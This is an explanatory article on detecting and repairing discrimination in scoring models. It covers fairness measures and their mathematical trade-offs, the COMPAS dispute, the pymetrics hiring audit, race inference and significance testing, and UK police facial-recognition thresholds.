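# Repairing a model found to discriminate: bias audits and retraining on fairness-aligned data

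## What it means for a model to discriminate, and the steps of a remedy

Employers, banks, courts and public agencies use statistical models to shortlist job applicants, approve loans, or estimate who will commit another crime. Many now also use models that write text or produce images. A model discriminates if it treats people worse because of a protected characteristic, which lawyers call disparate treatment, or if it applies a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages one protected group more than others, which they call disparate impact. Protected characteristics are traits such as race, sex, age, disability or nationality on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. An employer whose model takes points off every applicant who ticks "female" is engaging in disparate treatment. An employer whose model has no record of sex but takes points off for gaps in employment may still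 produce a disparate impact, since more women than men leave work to raise children. Deleting the column that records sex would end the open use of sex but would not change how the model scores employment gaps.

When an institution has evidence that its model disadvantages a group, perhaps from complaints or a journalist's analysis, it first checks the pattern with a bias audit, a planned measurement of whether outcomes or errors differ between groups and by how much. The audit is needed because a handful of complaints may reflect chance. The institution then decides whether to stop the system, restrict it, or leave it running during the repair. Next, it looks for the cause in the training data, since a bad label and a missing group need different corrections. It then collects, corrects, reweights or writes better data, checks them, and retrains the model. If the new model passes the tests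 that the old one failed, it goes back into use under monitoring. Otherwise, the institution retires it. Regulators and the people the model turned down may want answers at any point.

In practice, according to fairness guidance from the ICO (2023), the UK's data protection regulator, developers will move back and forth between stages, and a bias they discover late may send them back to redefine what the model predicts. The guidance also lists grounds for retiring a system: it falls short of its benchmarks, no longer serves its purpose, or has caused harm. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that a model already in use must be corrected too quickly for full retraining. That is true of a system nobody can switch off, but where staff can take over the screening for a few months, most of the time pressure goes away. This is a good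 reason to decide, before anyone changes the data, whether to stop using the model.

### Where a disparity enters

Most models that score people learn from labelled examples. Each example is a past case with a set of features (education, work history, test results) and a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, such as whether the person did well in the job. Training software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to the labels. The model then computes a score for each new applicant, and the system acts on everyone whose score is above a threshold. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word across an enormous training corpus of text people have written, which includes their prejudices.

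Labels can reflect past discrimination. If recruiters systematically undermarked people from certain backgrounds, to use an example from the ICO, a model trained to predict their marks will repeat the undermarking even when its predictions are perfect. An ordinary accuracy test cannot expose this, because the test labels come from the same recruiters.

A label can also be recorded accurately but measure the wrong thing. Nobody can directly observe whether someone is a "good employee", so developers use performance reviews or sales figures instead. Predictive policing models often rely on arrests, which depend on where officers patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Labels like these are called proxies because they stand in for what the institution cares about.

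Features can also be proxies for the protected characteristic. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and an engineering degree for being male. The ICO gives the less obvious case of a credit model that rewards correct capitalisation in loan applications and so may penalise people with dyslexia.

A model can also discriminate when its training data include too few people from a group. It then relies on patterns that hold for everyone else, which may not fit that group. Institutions create some of these gaps themselves. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the people it approved.

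Even a sound score can cause harm once a cut-off is applied to it. If two groups' scores are spread differently, a single cut-off will generally produce different error rates, and where to put it depends on which errors the institution most wants to avoid. Finally, a model may work well in the setting it was built for and badly elsewhere, as when a speech recogniser trained on one region's accent is used in another region. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which several US agencies issued under the previous administration, groups the sources of discrimination under data, opacity, and design and use. Opacity seems to belong in a different category, because it does not create a disparity but can hide one for years, sometimes even from the developer.

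### One screener, several measures

A hypothetical hiring screener illustrates how the usual measures work and how they can give different results. It screens 6,000 applicants from group A, of whom 3,000 are qualified, and 4,000 from group B, of whom 1,600 are qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome of interest. Here that outcome is being qualified, so the base rate is 50% for A and 40% for B.

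| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people it recommends | 2,400 | 1,120 |
| Unqualified people it recommends | 600 | 280 |
| Selection rate (recommended ÷ all applicants) | 3,000 ÷ 6,000 = 50% | 1,400 ÷ 4,000 = 35% |
| Share of the qualified it recommends | 2,400 ÷ 3,000 = 80% | 1,120 ÷ 1,600 = 70% |
| False positive rate (unqualified recommended ÷ all unqualified) | 600 ÷ 3,000 = 20% | 280 ÷ 2,400 = 11.7% |
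| False discovery rate (unqualified recommended ÷ all recommended) | 600 ÷ 3,000 = 20% | 280 ÷ 1,400 = 20% |

Group B's selection rate divided by group A's is 0.7, an impact ratio low enough to warrant scrutiny under the US four-fifths rule. The error rates also favor A. A qualified person from B has a 30% chance of rejection, against 20% for a qualified person from A, and an unqualified person from A is more likely to be recommended than one from B. A manager who sees only the shortlist would not notice the disparity, because four out of five recommended people in each group are qualified.

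Statistical (or demographic) parity means that both groups have the same selection rate. Equalised odds means that both groups have the same error rate among the qualified and the same error rate among the unqualified. Predictive parity means that both groups have the same false discovery rate. Calibration, which is closely related, requires that a given score correspond to the same probability of being qualified in both groups. The screener satisfies predictive parity and fails the others.

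### Why the measures cannot all agree

It is tempting to read that result as a defect that better engineering would remove. Some of it may be. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures are tied together by arithmetic. Write *p* for the base rate, *T* for the share of qualified people whom the model recommends, and FDR and FPR for the false discovery and false positive rates. Her equation then becomes

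$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times T$$

The derivation takes two steps. The model correctly recommends a share *pT* of the group, and the false discovery rate determines how many wrong recommendations it makes for each correct one. Dividing the share wrongly recommended by the unqualified share, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 11.7%, for group B. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same *T* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, and no choice of training data or algorithm can prevent this.

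Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached the same conclusion for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the qualified people of both groups, and equal average scores for the unqualified. They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Calibration forces each group's average score to equal its base rate, so the groups' averages differ by exactly the gap in base rates. But if qualified people average the same score in both groups, and unqualified people do too, the averages differ by the base-rate gap multiplied by the distance between the qualified and unqualified averages. When base rates differ, both statements can be true only if that distance is 1, which means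 a score of 1 for every qualified person and 0 for everyone else. The proof doesn't depend on how the score is computed, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so going back to human recruiters would not avoid the trade-off.

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that when two groups have the same error rates, the gap in their selection rates equals the gap in their base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. The gap in selection rates disappears only if the base rates match or if the model recommends qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than selecting at random.

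*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) goes further. It proves that when base rates are unequal, no useful and imperfect score can have even two of these three properties at once: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same error rates at every threshold, and the same meaning for each score. It also proves that passing a finite checklist of criteria cannot certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, the model violates some further criterion. The proof constructs the criterion that best picks out the remaining difference between the groups' data, which need not correspond to a harm that anyone suffers. This second theorem is therefore a good argument against certificates of fairness, but a weak one against setting targets.

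How much these results matter in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed a margin of five percentage points and found many possible models that meet three error measures together, so long as base rates differ by less than about 20 points. This is consistent with the theorems, because Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues in effect measured how unequal the base rates can be. The 20-point figure is not a guarantee, however. On one Ukrainian school-leaving test, where the base rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, they found no shortlist of any size that met all three constraints without losing precision. Splitting people by sex and race together tends to widen the gaps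 in base rates, which makes suitable models harder to find.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to US courts as a prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and followed 7,214 defendants for two years. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, the tool had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

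Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of bias, arguing that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. The company used the same records but pointed to predictive parity instead. ProPublica's own count gave that argument some support, since 63% of the black defendants with higher scores reoffended, as did 59% of the white ones. Chouldechova put the base rates in the data at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

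The gap in false positive rates can still harm black defendants. Chouldechova considered a case where judges give the maximum penalty to people with high scores and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average extra penalty for black defendants, compared with white defendants, is the difference between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a range of twelve months, that is about two and a half months. Different base rates explain how the gap arises, but they are a poor justification for the extra time.

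*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. Chouldechova raises the more fundamental concern that the label records arrests, and many offenders are never caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, the base rates may be wrong, and so may every measure that relies on the label.

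### Naming a repair target

An institution's promise to "make the model fair" therefore can't be checked unless it names a measure, a margin, and the measures it will allow to differ. In the table below, the invented screener's results for group A stay fixed, while its results for group B change to meet different targets.

| Target for group B | Qualified + unqualified recommended | Selection rate | Share of the qualified recommended | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
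|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 1,120 + 280 | 35% | 70% | 11.7% | 20% |
| Match both error rates | 1,280 + 480 | 44% | 80% | 20% | 27.3% |
| Match selection rate and share of the qualified | 1,280 + 720 | 50% | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Match share of the qualified and false discovery rate | 1,280 + 320 | 40% | 80% | 13.3% | 20% |
| Come within five points on all three error measures | 1,280 + 384 | 41.6% | 80% | 16% | 23.1% |

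Every new row adds the same 160 qualified people whom the screener passes over. The rows differ in how many unqualified people they also add, and so in what share of the selected applicants a later interviewer will find unqualified. The row that keeps the false discovery rate at 20% adds only 40 unqualified people. Lowering the threshold for group B would not ordinarily achieve that, because if the score is informative, applicants just below a cut-off are less likely to be qualified than those above it. The model would have to get better at distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants in group B, which usually requires better data about them. Changing the threshold for one group also treats applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid.

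The choice of measure depends mostly on whether selection harms or benefits people. Where selection brings a penalty, as with a fraud flag or a high risk score, the false positive rate measures how often the system penalizes people who don't warrant it. In hiring or lending, the false negative rate matters more because it measures how often the system passes over qualified people. Chouldechova shows that matching false positive rates in COMPAS while keeping predictive values equal would require the tool to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. She suggests that in some cases it is better to let the predictive values differ.

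A large practical advantage of selection rates is that auditors can compute them without knowing who was truly qualified. Bargh and colleagues think auditors rely on them too heavily for that reason. In their invented mortgage example, a bank selects 30% of younger applicants and 30% of more experienced ones, including 70% of the good payers in each group. An audit of selection rates would find no disparity, but the bank selects 25.6% of the younger applicants who will fail to repay, compared with 10% of the experienced ones. The researchers recommend examining base rates before relying on selection rates.

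Repairing the data to equalize a chosen measure can leave discrimination that the measure does not detect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity. Data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a marker such as the name, still showed a disparity of about 10%. The chosen measure therefore needs to be checked against evidence that the repair did not affect. The ICO wants the choice of measure, the reasons for it and the trade-offs recorded. They should be written down before retraining begins, when nobody yet knows which measure will make the new model look fairest.

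## Confirming the pattern with a bias audit

Before calculating anything, an auditor should write down the measure, the decision the audit examines, the groups it compares and the period it covers, since each of these choices can make a disparity look larger or smaller.

Even the decision being audited can be hard to define. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real recommendations by pymetrics, a company whose models scored job applicants on how they played online games. The researchers counted every score of 0.5 or above as a recommendation, as the company does in its own publications. But some employers split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five tiers. If an employer interviews only the top tier, an audit at 0.5 examines a cut-off the employer does not use.

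An audit that covers only a few weeks may include too few applicants to reveal a pattern, while one that covers several years may mix results from different versions of the model. The choice of groups also matters, because an audit that records only "white" and "non-white" cannot find a disparity that affects black applicants but not Asian ones. Hiring audits mostly use selection rates to measure disparities.

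### Finding out who belongs to which group

Institutions often do not know the race, or even the sex, of the people their models score, sometimes because of legal restrictions. According to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricted what lenders could collect to stop them from discriminating on purpose, and France collects no racial statistics. Official US data on employees may also shrink, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026), which regulates employment discrimination, has proposed to stop requiring workforce reports from larger employers.

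The most direct solution is to ask people. This avoids guesswork, but if the question is optional, those who answer may differ from those who don't. If applicants who expect discrimination are more likely to leave it blank, the audit will underrepresent them when it measures disparity. In the pymetrics data, 59.8% of applicants gave no race. Not all of them declined to answer, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Over half of the applicants also have no recorded sex or country, which suggests that many never saw the questions.

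When nobody has asked, auditors often infer race from names and addresses. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the probability that a person belongs to group *r* from the person's surname and area of residence:

$$\text{probability of group } r = \frac{a_r\,b_r}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k}$$

Here *a* is the share of people with that surname who belong to a group, *b* is the share of the whole group that lives in that area, and the sum covers every group. Suppose half the people with some surname are black and half are white, and 2 in 10,000 of the country's black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents live in a certain area. The formula gives a person with that surname in that area a two-thirds probability of being black. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will label all of these people black, although a third of them are white. The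 formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race, and this assumption fails wherever relatives live near each other.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a method that infers race partly from first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the people it labelled black, 74% had described themselves as black, but it labelled 32% of black voters white.

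Errors of this size can hide a serious disparity. The invented screener from the previous section recommends 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Suppose an inference method misclassifies a third of group B as group A and a tenth of group A as group B, with errors unrelated to anyone's score. The apparent selection rates become 47.0% and 37.8%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to just over 0.80, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

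Real errors in inferring race are rarely so neutral. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. With self-reported race, black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. With inferred race, the gap was $3.42. Inference instead reduced the gap for Hispanic voters from $3.55 to $3.32 and for Asian voters from $2.04 to $1.77. Mixing up the groups would by itself have cut the black–white gap to $1.71, so something else must have increased it, probably that the method most easily identifies black people in mostly black areas, where premiums were higher. Because these premiums were matched partly by ZIP code, the distortion might be smaller in an audit of, say, game scores. But an auditor can't tell whether inference is overstating or understating a gap without self-reported race for at least a sample of the people.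 Without that sample, it is safer to report a range of possible disparities than a single figure.

A further objection to inferring sex from first names is that a prediction should not override what people say about their own gender. Dong and Wang make this objection, but argue that group totals built from such predictions can still validly measure discrimination against women. This makes sense if the discrimination depends on the gender a name suggests. But the totals cannot measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, because the method is liable to mislabel them or leave them out. Dong and Wang would therefore permit inference only where an audit needs it to fight discrimination and there is no reasonable alternative.

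An institution can also give the data to a trusted third party, so that the people who run the model don't have to handle information about anyone's race. In the pymetrics study, for example, the company gave university researchers anonymised IDs, scores and self-reported demographics. Their agreement required the researchers to encrypt the data, log who used it, and delete everything within 24 hours of the agreement's end. It also barred them from trying to identify anyone. During a 30-day review, the company could remove confidential information from a draft but could not veto the findings. It could also start repairs during the review and have the paper mention them. Using a third party does not fill in missing answers, and if the third party has to match scores to race data from elsewhere, the matching may fail more often for some groups than for others. Other people also cannot easily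 check the result, because the researchers cannot pass the data on.

### Measuring the gap and testing for chance

The invented screener's impact ratio is 0.70, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether the gap could be luck. The usual check is a two-sample test that pools both groups to estimate a common selection rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{s_A n_A + s_B n_B}{n_A + n_B}, \qquad z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

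Here *s* is a group's selection rate and *n* is its number of applicants. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that luck would typically produce if both groups had the same chance of selection. The screener recommended 4,400 of 10,000 applicants, so the pooled rate is 0.44. With 6,000 people in group A and 4,000 in group B, the standard error is about 0.0101, and *z* is 0.15 ÷ 0.0101, or about 14.8. By convention, auditors treat a value of 1.96 or more as statistically significant, because luck produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. A value of 14.8 is so far above that threshold that luck is not a believable explanation for the gap.

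With 30 applicants per group, the same selection rates would mean 15 recommendations in group A and 10 or 11 in group B. The impact ratio would still be about 0.70, but the standard error would rise to 0.128 and *z* would fall to about 1.2. Recommending one or two more people from group B would raise the ratio to 0.80. The audit would therefore be inconclusive, which is different from finding no disparity. For *z* to reach 1.96 at these selection rates, the auditor would need about 84 people in each group. With 30 per group and 15 recommendations in group A, *z* would reach 1.96 only if recommendations in group B fell to 7.

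In a large sample, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If the screener recommended 47% of group B, *z* would be 2.9 even though the impact ratio would be 0.94. US practitioners therefore look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a *z* of at least 1.96 before they call a gap adverse impact. A significant result means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show what caused it.

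The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is in doubt. The rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared unconstitutional in June. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that withdrawing the guidelines will not end employers' liability for disparate impact. An institution can also still use 0.8 as a rough threshold for deciding which gaps in its model's outcomes to investigate.

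### Testing many jobs at once

Luck becomes harder to rule out when an audit covers many jobs. If an auditor tests 1,000 jobs in which two groups have equal chances, about 50 will still reach a z-score of 1.96 in either direction. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, but fewer among jobs with few applicants, where luck can easily produce a big gap.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by using each job's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both groups had equal chances. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a limit of 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that job and every job ranked before it. Suppose ten jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and five above 0.05. Without the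 correction, the auditor would flag the first five jobs. With it, the limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor flags only the first three. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs to 5%. This share is again the false discovery rate, applied here to the audit's flags instead of the screener's recommendations.

Bommasani and colleagues use corrected results for their main findings but suggest that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much in enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate an individual employer whose position shows adverse impact. An institution planning a repair has reason to keep both lists of flagged jobs. The corrected list better shows how widespread the problem is, while the longer, uncorrected list helps the institution choose which jobs to test again on new applicants, when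 a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary second test.

### What the pymetrics average concealed

The pymetrics study shows how much a bias audit's findings depend on breaking down the results. It covers 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in the pymetrics database. It also tried to debias every model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact.

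When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule, in line with an earlier analysis by pymetrics. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, excluding positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

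| Group | Average impact ratio across positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.87 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 0.84 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 0.92 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
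| White | 0.96 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction removes 40 of the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants, so chance could account for most of that pattern. It leaves 82 of the 136 flags for black applicants. These positions received about 40,000 applications from black applicants, roughly a quarter of their total, and 31% of black applicants applied to at least one. If black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as each position's most selected group, 11,513 more applications from black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

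Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, illustrates the contrast using the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 60% of black applicants and 50% of white applicants for the warehouse job, but only 30% of black applicants and 40% of white applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, each group has a selection rate of 45%, although the impact ratio in finance is 0.75.

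An average can also hide disparities that don't cancel out, when a few bad positions are outnumbered by many acceptable ones. This probably explains more of the pymetrics result than cancellation does, since only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants after correction. Grouping positions by occupation did little to reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for black applicants was 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction and 8 after it. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

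US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues regard the pooled analysis as improper or at least incomplete. They add that New York City's guidance on its audit law appears to allow auditors to combine data from several employers. Breaking the results down by position also narrows the search when repairing a model, because about 23% of positions account for 80% of the applications from black applicants that were affected by adverse impact.

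The researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so it is unclear why adverse impact remained after the company's debiasing. One plausible reason is that a developer has to test a model before launch on whoever is available, and the people who later apply for a particular job may be quite different. Similarly, a model that treats groups alike across a whole company may not do so at one branch, where a different mix of people applies.

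### Combined groups and repeated rejection

An audit of sex alone would have found very little adverse impact at pymetrics. After correction, 1.8% of the positions tested showed adverse impact on women and 0.1% on men. When the researchers combined sex with race, they found that 44% of applications from black women and 35% of those from black men went to positions with adverse impact on their group, compared with 26% for black applicants as a whole.

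Part of that increase arises because an impact ratio compares each group with the most selected one, and the highest selection rate among eight groups is more likely to be high by chance than the highest among four. The average ratio for white applicants also fell, from 0.96 to 0.91 for white women and 0.92 for white men, even though the models hadn't changed. Bommasani and colleagues reasonably conclude that the racial disparities look similar for both sexes.

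Each further split also leaves fewer people in each group, and tests on small groups detect only the largest gaps. When individual jobs have too few applicants, the auditor can measure the gap within each job and combine the results, as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does. This recovers some of the statistical power of a pooled analysis while still comparing only people who applied for the same job. However, it can miss gaps that favor different groups in different jobs.

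Comparing groups also reveals little about whether the same individuals are repeatedly rejected. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than expected from each position's rejection rate if the decisions were independent. An earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies showed no such excess. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 pymetrics models before the risk of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An employer that audits only its own positions cannot detect this pattern because it doesn't know what happened to the same applicants elsewhere.

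### What an outside auditor can learn

Bommasani and colleagues had far more access than most outsiders get. An outsider who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still estimate a gap in selection rates, provided the inputs resemble the people the model scores in practice. The auditor can rebuild the model from its answers, but that amounts to copying the owner's product. The auditor can also sample each group and compare the averages, but this can take a large number of queries and doesn't show which applicants account for the gap.

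Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a compromise that chooses queries comparing people from different groups and learns the pattern of those comparisons without trying to recover the whole model. It estimates how large the gap is, which group it favors and where among the applicants it is widest. A variant tolerates some false answers from an owner who wants to hide a disparity. Still, queries alone cannot show whether the people the model rejected were qualified, or what employers did with its recommendations. A chatbot may have no applicant records to count, so auditors instead compare its replies to the two prompts in each counterfactual pair.

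In a US disparate-impact case over an employer's model, the claimant must first show a disparity. If the employer then shows that the model serves a business need, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Few claimants could afford to train a rival to a large commercial model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, suggest training as few as seven small models that strike different balances between prediction error and the gap in selection rates, then using a formula to extrapolate the best balance that a model as large as the disputed one could achieve. If the disputed model falls well short of that, a less discriminatory model with similar performance probably exists.

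This would be much cheaper than training a rival model, but the claimant would still need test data, and the employer would have to hand over a small sample of the training data and disclose the sizes of the model and its training set. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data, so a court might reasonably want to see it work on a real hiring model first.

### Writing up what the audit did not test

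The audit report should give the number of people behind every rate and list what the audit left out. Bommasani and colleagues set a good example by stating the limits of their study. They examined one vendor, pymetrics, whose game-based tests may differ from tools that read CVs. They had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted performance. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost, or how hiring managers used its recommendations.

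They also expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. About 62% of applicants either gave no race or chose one outside the four groups in the study, so the counts miss affected people, and some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. This reasoning is persuasive for the number of people affected, but less so for the size of the disparity, which could be larger or smaller among applicants who did not state their race.

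An audit that compares possible repairs should also report how much its results change when the auditor reruns it. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested this with US census survey data. Rerunning the audit with complete race and sex labels, but a different random seed and sample of records, changed which repair method it recommended 54% of the time. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation less often, in 37% of comparisons. The combination of race and sex that the model served worst also differed between reruns in about 58% of cases. An institution that plans to collect more data on its worst-served group should therefore check that the same group is worst served in several runs.

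Tomar's proposed standard lists nine items for auditors to disclose, including the baseline needed to interpret each rate and the effects on combined groups. The report should also identify untested positions. For black applicants at pymetrics, 974 of the 1,746 positions were untested, and it would be a mistake to list them as positions where the audit found no adverse impact.

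## Deciding whether to stop the system

After an audit confirms a disparity, finding the cause can take months, and the institution has to decide how to treat people in the meantime. Some laws require institutions to withdraw a discriminatory system. Where no such law applies, managers' best option depends on how the model's errors affect people and what would temporarily replace it.

### The options and their costs

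| Option | Whom it protects | Main cost | Evidence that favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | Everyone the model would wrongly reject or flag | People who benefit from the service wait or go without | The harm is severe or hard to reverse, and no restriction removes it |
| Return to human decisions | People whom staff would treat better than the model does | Staff time and slower decisions | Staff show a smaller disparity than the model on the same cases |
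| Change the threshold | People whose scores fall between the old and new cut-offs | More errors of the opposite kind | Tests at several thresholds, on realistic cases, show the disparity shrinking |
| Remove one function | People whom that function harms | Every user loses the function | The harm comes from one output that engineers can switch off separately |
| Narrow the use | People in the jobs, places or groups where the model does badly | Staff must handle the excluded cases | Audit results show where the model does well |
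| Replace the model | Potentially everyone, but only once the new model is running | Money, time and unfamiliar errors | An independent test on cases like the institution's own |
| Continue with warnings | People whose cases staff check properly | Little money, but the harm continues wherever staff trust the output | Records show that staff catch the model's errors equally well for every group |

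A rough count of the people affected helps in deciding whether to stop the system. The invented hiring screener passes over 160 qualified people in group B whom it would recommend if it served both groups equally well. If the employer screens the same number of applicants every month and the repair takes six months, 960 people would miss a recommendation while the screener stayed on. Most of them can apply elsewhere. A family that loses its benefits because of a false fraud flag may be unable to pay the rent, so the case for stopping a welfare-fraud model completely, as Amsterdam did, is much stronger.

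Restricting where the system is used can remove much of the harm with less disruption than stopping it entirely. The pymetrics audit, for example, traced most of the adverse impact on black applicants to under a quarter of positions, so switching off the models there would have left most of the service running. But there were many positions the audit could not test, and an employer that kept using the models for those positions would have no evidence of whether the models discriminated.

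Whichever option the institution chooses, it should keep a copy of the model, its settings and its logs. Otherwise, it may be unable to find out what went wrong or whom the errors affected.

### Auditing the human alternative

Going back to human decisions may be less cautious than it seems, because recruiters, loan officers and police officers can discriminate too. If the model learned from their past decisions, its bias may have come from them.

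The institution can check this before it switches. It draws a random sample of recent applications, hides the model's scores, asks the usual staff to decide, and computes the same measure the model failed. The minimum of 84 people per group from the earlier significance test would be too few, because a sample that small would, by chance, miss a real gap as large as the screener's about half the time. A few hundred per group would be safer.

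Suppose the employer's recruiters recommend 75% of the qualified applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B. Returning to the recruiters would raise the number of qualified people rejected from 600 to 750 in group A and from 480 to 640 in group B. If the recruiters instead recommend 75% in each group, rejections of qualified people still rise to 750 in group A but fall to 400 in group B. This removes the disparity, but the employer rejects 70 more qualified people in total. An employer might reasonably accept that for a few months, but it should know about the additional rejections when it decides.

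The model's score can influence staff who see it before they decide, so their decisions need to be measured separately. Having a person make the final decision does not necessarily remove the bias, although the British police relied heavily on the assumption that it does.

### The Police National Database

UK police use the Police National Database to identify unknown people in pictures from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. Face-matching software compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs, gives each comparison a similarity score, and lists the best matches. If the police set a threshold, the list leaves out matches that score below it. A trained operator then looks through the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator accepts. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software reports around 25,000 searches a month.

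The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, had commissioned those tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The department received draft findings of potential bias in March 2024, according to the policing minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under, according to police documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

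The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but also recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

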